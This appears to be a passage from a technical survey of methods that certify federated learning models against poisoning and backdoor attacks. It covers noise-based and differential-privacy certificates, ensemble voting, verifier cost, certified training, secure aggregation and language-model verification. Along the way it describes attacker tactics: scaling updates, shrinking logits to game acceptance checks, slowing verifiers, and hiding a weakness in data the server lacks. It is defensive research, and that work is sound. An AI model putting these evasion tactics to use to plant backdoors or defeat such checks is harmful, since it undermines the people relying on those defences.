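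Another way around the missing data is to assume a general limit on how strongly each round's result depends on the previous one. *SparseFed* (2021) derives a bound this way, without assuming how many devices take part or in how many rounds the attacker is present. The bound accounts for error that builds up from round to round, which the method reduces by making updates sparse, so that fewer weights change. *SparseFed* states that the bound may not be tight. The server would still have to check predictions over all the weights within the bound.

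### Hiding the attack in noise

The remaining certificates do not use enclosures. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to the model so that a small malicious change makes little difference to the result. After averaging the updates, the server shrinks the model if its Euclidean length exceeds a limit ρ, adds random noise of size σ to every weight, and sends it out. When training ends, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model and uses their most common prediction.

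The certificate promises that this prediction is the same as it would have been with clean training data, as long as the backdoor changed each poisoned example by less than a certain radius. If R attackers all poison to the same extent, the formula simplifies to

radius = σ / (R · a · L) × √( K / 2Π )

Here a is one attacker's influence, the product of its weight in the average, the factor by which it scales its update, its number of local steps, its step size and the share of its data that it poisons. L limits how sensitive gradients are to changes in the data. K measures how clearly the top class wins the vote, and is 0.316 if that class gets 70% of the vote and the runner-up gets 10%. Π is the product of one factor for each honest round after the attack, and each factor is less than 1.

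The number of malicious clients therefore has no fixed limit, but doubling it halves the radius. More noise increases the radius but lowers accuracy.

The proof assumes a convex loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks, and Xie and colleagues ran their experiments on logistic regression. The proof also assumes that all attackers attack in the same round, behave honestly in every other round, and produce their updates by training on poisoned data and scaling the result. The guarantee doesn't cover a client that produces its weights some other way.

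Later honest rounds should help, because each multiplies Π by 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1, where Φ is the normal distribution function. In theory, the model could tolerate a backdoor of any size after enough honest rounds. But in the experiments, more rounds didn't increase the largest certified radius. Xie and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems.

The arithmetic suggests a reason that is harder to fix. At ρ/σ = 3 the factor is 0.9973, so it takes hundreds of rounds to make a real difference. But logistic regression on MNIST has about 7,850 weights, and noise of size σ on each has a total length of about 89σ, roughly 30 times the maximum length the server allows for the model. Training could achieve hardly anything with that much noise, and with much less noise the factor is practically 1. Whatever the noise level, an attacker who waits until training is nearly over, like the one in the 2021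 experiments, leaves few later rounds for the factor to have an effect.

### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy also relies on noise, but its original purpose is to hide whether any one person's data was used. When applied to clients, it requires that replacing one client changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. The server achieves this by limiting the size of each client's update and adding noise to the total.

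The same property limits what a malicious client can do, since swapping an honest client for a malicious one is a replacement too. With m malicious clients, the factor is at most e^(mε). Suppose that, without an attack, training produces a model that gives an image the label y with probability p_y and the next most likely label with probability p_z. In the worst case the attack divides the first probability by e^(mε) and multiplies the second by it, so y remains the most likely label as long as

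m < ln(p_y / p_z) / 2ε

With p_y = 0.9 and p_z = 0.05, the numerator is 2.89, so the guarantee covers one malicious client at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1. It holds for any update those clients send in any round, provided that ε accounts for all of training.

A small ε again reduces accuracy because it requires a lot of noise. The guarantee also applies only to the most likely result of many random training runs. A single model could give a different result, so the server would have to train many models to estimate the probabilities and then let them vote. Sosnin and colleagues describe the existing certificates from differential privacy as statistical guarantees for limited poisoning scenarios. According to Xie and colleagues, CRFL generally needs less noise because it protects predictions rather than privacy.

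Abstract Gradient Training can in turn reduce the accuracy lost to differential privacy when one party holds the data. If its bounds show that replacing a few training examples could not change a prediction, the model needs less noise to hide any one of them. In three classification tasks, this kept accuracy close to its noise-free level at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the standard method needed.

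### Hardening the honest clients

In *FLIP* (2023), honest clients search for patterns that would work as triggers on the current model, then train it to classify images carrying those patterns correctly. The paper's theory links this training to a lower success rate for backdoors, with ordinary accuracy preserved. FLIP doesn't certify individual predictions against a stated number of malicious clients, and every honest client must run the search. The defence also depends on honest updates reaching the shared model, which they don't when malicious clients control the median.

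### Voting among many models

Voting among models can give a guarantee against arbitrary updates without requiring noise or the clients' data. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, train many separate models, each on a small random group of clients, and use the most common prediction. They treat a model as fully compromised if its group contains even one malicious client, so the guarantee doesn't depend on what that client sends, when it attacks, or whether malicious clients are a majority in the group.

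Let n now be the total number of clients, m the number of malicious ones and k the group size. The share of possible groups without a malicious client is C(n − m, k)/C(n, k). In the worst case, every other group switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between them by twice the share of groups affected. The prediction is safe if

p_y − p_z > 2 − 2 · C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

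where p_y and p_z are the shares of models that vote for the winner and the runner-up. Without further assumptions about how the models train, no larger number of malicious clients can be guaranteed.

On MNIST, Cao and colleagues used 1,000 clients and trained 500 models, each on a group of ten clients. With 20 malicious clients, 18% of the possible groups contain at least one, so the winning label needs a lead of 37 percentage points. The certified accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly and provably unaffected by that many malicious clients, was 88%. It fell to zero at 61 malicious clients because, at these settings, the formula can certify an image against at most 60, even if all 500 models agree on it. That maximum includes an allowance for having sampled only 500 groups.

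A second experiment used phone sensor data from 30 people to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. The researchers trained a model on each of the 435 possible pairs of people, so the result didn't depend on sampling. Certified accuracy reached zero when nine of the 30 clients (30%) were malicious.

Smaller groups let the vote tolerate more malicious clients, but each model then learns from less data. Even a unanimous vote guarantees nothing unless more than half the groups are free of malicious clients. With 500 clients, groups can have up to 64 members if 1% of clients are malicious, and up to six if 10% are. If 35% are malicious, as in the 2021 experiments, each client would have to train alone.

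The drawback is the large number of models. Cao and colleagues trained 500, and each prediction requires running all of them. With no malicious clients, their ensemble was also less accurate than a single model trained across all clients.

*FLCert* (2022) develops the same approach and can also assign each client to only one group. Each malicious client can then change only one vote, so the winning label withstands m malicious clients if it leads by at least 2m votes, assuming it wins ties. For example, if 20 groups split 15 to 3 between the top two labels, the lead of 12 covers six malicious clients. Using separate groups requires fewer models, but the models may perform unevenly when clients hold different classes, since some random groups may lack a class entirely.

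Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *CARVY-FL*, address this by mixing clients with different data in every group. The server asks each client for one short round of training, infers from the updates which clients have similar data, and spreads those clients across the groups. In image classification, the certificates covered nearly twice as many malicious clients as with random groups. But the grouping depends on what clients send, so a malicious client might change the make-up of groups it doesn't belong to, which the rule of 2m votes doesn't account for. Nakada and colleagues say their attack experiments only partly address how malicious clients are placed.

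A vote certificate also covers only one exact input. To cover every version of an image within a perturbation bound, the server would have to verify the separate models over that bound, for example with zonotopes.

Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining voting with their own method. With voting alone, one malicious client means the whole group is treated as compromised, even if the other nine are honest. If bounds on training could prove that this client could not change the group's prediction, the group's vote would still count, and the ensemble would tolerate more malicious clients. In federated learning, that proof would again require the honest clients' data or intervals computed by the clients themselves.

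## Can a real federated system afford certification?

A server that relies on certification must finish its proofs before it can safely send out a new model. The delay is the number of certification images multiplied by the time per image. Zizzo and colleagues say only that a proof can take a few seconds on complex data, but Singh and colleagues timed DeepZ on networks of very similar design.

DeepZ averaged at most 2 seconds per image on a convolutional MNIST network with about 3,600 ReLUs, and 39 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network with about 62,000. The 2021 networks are similar in size, with about 4,500 and 55,000 ReLUs. At these speeds, one check on a 14-core processor would take about 33 minutes with 1,000 MNIST images, or 65 minutes with 100 CIFAR-10 images.

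Zizzo and colleagues don't report how long a training round lasts. If phones needed five minutes per round, the proofs would take about seven times as long as the round on MNIST and 13 times as long on CIFAR-10. Over 2,000 rounds, the proofs would take 46 days on MNIST and 90 on CIFAR-10. A group of hospitals that trains once a night could easily run an hour of proofs between rounds.

The CIFAR-10 estimate is probably too low. Singh and colleagues measured those 39 seconds on a network trained with certified training, which tends to leave fewer unstable ReLUs, so an ordinary adversarially trained network should take longer. Certifying at several bounds adds time.

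The server can shorten the wait by dividing the images among machines, because each proof is independent. With ten machines, the two checks would take about three and seven minutes. The server could also start the next round while the proofs run, and discard that round if they fail. Certifying only every tenth round would cut the work by 90%, but clients might use a poisoned model for up to nine rounds, which the server would then have to discard. Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend certification mainly for safety- or security-critical uses because it takes so much computation.

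### Larger networks and faster verifiers

Verification time can grow much faster than the network. For a network with n layers of at most N neurons each, DeepPoly needs on the order of n² · N³ operations, so doubling the width can multiply the work by eight and doubling the depth by four. In *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), DeepPoly took about 41 hours to analyse one CIFAR-10 image on an 18-layer network with a perturbation bound of 8/255. At that rate, 100 images would take nearly six months.

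Graphics chips (GPUs) can make certification much faster. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPUPoly proved robustness for a 34-layer network with a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. At that speed, 100 images would take less than four seconds. GPUPoly processes many neurons at once and uses the fact that each neuron in a convolution depends on only a small part of the previous layer to avoid unnecessary work. It also starts with interval bounds, which are quick to compute, and skips the slower calculation where those bounds are sufficient.

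How much that last shortcut helps depends on how clients train. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, a conference summary of the same work, GPUPoly is no faster than DeepPoly on networks trained with PGD, probably because the interval bounds on such networks are too loose to prove much. The 2021 defence has to check PGD-trained networks, so the 34.5 milliseconds is weak evidence of its running time.

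Newer verifiers combine fast bounds with case-splitting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks and six additional ones. The previous year's contest had eight teams and 25 benchmarks in total (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

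The 2026 rules cap the combined time limits for each benchmark at six hours. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main tasks, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties within time limits that averaged 20 minutes each. Some allowed only one pixel to change, while others allowed changes to the whole picture.

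The 94% makes verification look easier than it would be for a federated server. Nearly a third of the tasks involved a sentence classifier with only about 4,000 parameters. On two CIFAR-100 networks with up to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of tasks with a limit of 100 seconds per task. The benchmark's designers had removed the images that a simple verifier could verify, so a random sample would be easier. Still, checking 100 images with that limit could take up to 2.8 hours.

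A fast verifier is also of little use if its results are wrong. The organisers recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for the winner. Vibecheck, which came second, solved 3,108 tasks without such an error. Its developers built it in two months using an AI coding assistant, so writing a competitive verifier may no longer be a major obstacle.

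### Training a model that is easy to certify

Ordinary adversarial training lowers the error on the worst images PGD can find. Its objective does not include the looseness of a verifier's bounds, which can differ greatly between two sets of weights that give the same outputs.

Suppose a network should return its input x, which is currently 0.5. Consider two ways to compute it:

first network: max(0, x + 2) − 2
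second network: max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

At a perturbation bound of 0.4, x stays positive and DeepZ gives the exact range for both networks, 0.1 to 0.9. At a bound of 1, x lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The first network's ReLU still has only positive inputs, so its range remains exact. Both ReLUs in the second network are now unstable, and DeepZ gives a range of −0.875 to 1.875. The two networks produce identical outputs under PGD, so nothing in adversarial training favors the first.

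Certified training does have one, because it includes the computed bounds in the training objective. One current method, MTL-IBP, mixes two losses:

loss = (1 − α) · loss on PGD examples + α · worst loss allowed by interval bounds

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. A higher value pushes training towards networks that are easier to verify, but usually reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat.

Zizzo and colleagues avoided certified training in 2021 because it had lower accuracy and no federated version. Another reason was that training with more accurate abstractions could lead to worse certified results, which was still an open problem. They thought researchers should settle such questions before trying to make the method federated.

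Ladner and colleagues give recent results for MTL-IBP, using α,β-CROWN with up to 1,000 seconds per image:

| Dataset and bound | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images unresolved at the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
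| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The honest CIFAR-10 model of 2021 had 72.71% ordinary accuracy and zero certified accuracy at 8/255. Certified training now gives 35.49% certified accuracy at that bound, with ordinary accuracy about 15 points lower. Training accounts for only part of the improvement, because the networks differ and α,β-CROWN is a much stronger verifier than DeepZ. The older model may not be much less robust than the newer one, since its 40.24% accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on its robust accuracy and 35.49% is a lower limit for the newer model.

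The main gain for a federated server would be a certified accuracy above zero at the bound the clients train against. The acceptance rule would then no longer depend entirely on the certifiable loss at that bound. An attacker can lower that loss by shrinking the logits.

The strongest proofs are still slow. In a set of 100 images, the standard CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 would leave about one unresolved, adding 22 minutes on average. The wide network at 2/255 would leave about 14, adding nearly four hours. The server can set a shorter time limit and count unresolved images as uncertified, which is sound but lowers the score.

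An attacker could also try to slow down the proofs. The competition included networks altered by Relusplitter, a program that makes stable ReLUs unstable without changing what the network computes. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 tasks in that benchmark, but a simple verifier without case-splitting solved only 43%. A malicious client that did something similar within the fixed architecture could make the server waste time or refuse the round, though it would not get a false proof accepted.

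These accuracy figures come from centralized training, not federated trials. Clients would have to compute interval bounds as well as adversarial examples, which is extra work for a phone. Aggregation could also undo some of the benefit, because the bounds depend on all the weights together, and an average or median of the clients' weights is a network that no client has trained.

### Clean data that resembles the clients' data

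The server in the 2021 experiments held 6,000 MNIST images for its tests and proofs. If the remaining 54,000 training images were divided evenly among the 500 clients, each client had 108, and the server had about 55 times as much data as each client. In many federated systems the server has little or no such data, which is one reason to use federated learning.

Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, make a similar assumption for a different defence. Their server trains a reference model on a trusted public dataset that covers every class, then looks for client models whose internal activity on that dataset is unusual. They admit that the assumption "may look very strong" but argue that public datasets are common in fields such as health. They tested their detector on heart signals and movement data.

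Public data may not resemble the clients' data. Suppose a tenth of users have a type of camera missing from the server's data, and the server finds a certified accuracy of 91.4% on everyone else's images. The certified accuracy for all users could be from 82.3% to 92.3%, and for the missing group it could be zero. An attacker who knows that this group is missing can confine the weakness to its images, on which the server runs no proofs.

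Large differences between clients can also make honest rounds look like attacks. Suppose each client has images of only two of the ten digits, so a fifth of clients have any given digit. In a quorum of five, the chance that at least three clients have it is about 6%. In the other 94% of rounds, clients without the digit may determine the median, and the combined model may get worse at recognizing it. A server with balanced data would detect the decline and might refuse the model, but the next quorum would probably have the same problem.

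Zizzo and colleagues assigned data to clients at random, so their results don't show how the acceptance rule behaves in a real federated system. A larger quorum would make rounds steadier, but clients with a rare class would still be in the minority under the median. Looser thresholds would let through more honest models but also more poisoned ones.

Clients could instead run the proofs on their own images and vote on the model, as in Andreina and colleagues' scheme. This would cover more kinds of data without moving any of it. But a phone would take far longer to run the proofs than a 14-core processor, and malicious clients could vote dishonestly.

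### Hidden updates

Secure aggregation hides individual updates by adding random numbers that cancel in the total. Suppose one client's value for a weight is 3 and another's is 5, and the two share a secret random number, 40. The first sends 3 + 40 = 43 and the second sends 5 − 40 = −35. The server adds these to get 8, the correct total, without learning either client's value. Real protocols do this for every weight and many pairs of clients, and handle clients that drop out.

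The server can still certify the combined model, but it can no longer sort the individual values to find a median. Cryptographic protocols can compute a median on hidden values, but this takes much more computation and communication than computing a sum.

Without the median, certification has to stop many more attacks, because a single malicious client can replace the model by scaling up its update. If 10% of clients are malicious, 41% of quorums of five contain at least one, while 0.8% have a malicious majority. If every attack led to a refusal, completing 2,000 useful rounds would take about 3,400 rounds without the median, compared with 2,017 with it. If 35% of clients were malicious, it would take more than 17,000 rounds without the median.

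### What cryptographic proofs can establish

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. A client could use one to show that the length of its hidden update is below a limit. This would prevent the crude scaling attack and bring the protection of secure aggregation closer to that of a robust rule. But a small update can still carry a backdoor, as Fenaux and colleagues showed by breaking norm clipping.

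A more ambitious proof could show that a client ran the required training program on a fixed set of data. This would rule out arbitrary weights but not false labels, since the program would run correctly on poisoned examples too.

Han, Buyukates and colleagues (2023), in *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, use such proofs in the opposite direction, so that clients can check the server. The server's filter has two stages:

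1. It compares each client's model with the previous global model and with that client's earlier model. If any similarity is too low, it moves to the second stage.
2. It measures each model's distance from the previous global model and removes those that are unusually far away.

The server then proves to the clients that it applied the filter correctly. The filter looks at only the second-to-last layer, because proofs about the whole network would take too much computation. A malicious update that left this layer almost unchanged could therefore pass, and the server's proof would still be valid. The filter also needs to see individual updates. Han and colleagues assume that at least half the clients are honest and that attackers don't adapt to the defence.

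A valid cryptographic proof shows that someone followed a procedure, while a robustness proof shows how the resulting model behaves on certain inputs. Neither proof rules out hidden weaknesses in the model outside what it covers.

The two kinds of proof could be combined. Ladner and colleagues describe growing research on verifiers that output proofs others can check, and want future competitions to require them. With these proofs, a federated server could hand the slow verification to an outside company without having to trust its software. If the server also proved in zero knowledge that the checks had succeeded, clients could confirm the result without seeing its secret certification images. Generating the zero-knowledge proof would add computation to a process that is already slow.

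### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound than the convolutional networks in the 2021 experiments. Their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and zonotopes can only approximate such products.

The 2026 competition included two small vision transformers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. At a bound of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties, while another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200. ACT's result needs further checking because the benchmark's designers removed most images with known adversarial examples and warn that this version may not expose unsound verifiers.

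Work on language models has mostly covered smaller parts of the network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. A full enclosure would need about 590,000 error terms for each attention score. The method avoids storing them by bounding the formula directly, which takes about a second per sample in the first layer. The guarantee covers where attention goes when the input changes slightly, but not the text the model writes. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses zonotopes, and accepts an incomplete verifier as the usual trade-off for handling large networks.

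Federated fine-tuning of language models doesn't remove this problem. Clients often train a small set of added weights and freeze the rest of the model. The updates are much smaller, but the server still has to pass its bounds through the whole model to prove anything about the output.

It is also unclear what the server should prove. For images, it can require that every picture within a small distance of a given picture receives the same label. Text has no equally natural measure of distance, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. To prove a useful property such as "the model never writes insecure code because of a hidden phrase", the server would also need exact definitions of insecure code and of the phrases to consider.

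One way to make the problem manageable is to verify only a small part of the system, as the competition does with its sentence classifiers. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The verifier checks a box that contains the lists for several paraphrases of one sentence. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of these tasks, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for the other 662. But the proofs cover only the small network, and a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

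Covering all possible text is far harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier which can only query the model may have to try them all. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. A general limit on how fast the output can change would not help much either, because such limits measure distance between the numbers that represent words, get looser with every layer, and restrict the sharply focused attention that some tasks need.

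The same work recommends proving properties only for inputs with a definite structure, such as all strings that match a pattern. For a fixed prompt with one free token, a server could run all 50,000 versions. Two free tokens would give 2.5 billion versions, and the server's operator would have to know in advance which prompt the attacker's phrase would appear in.
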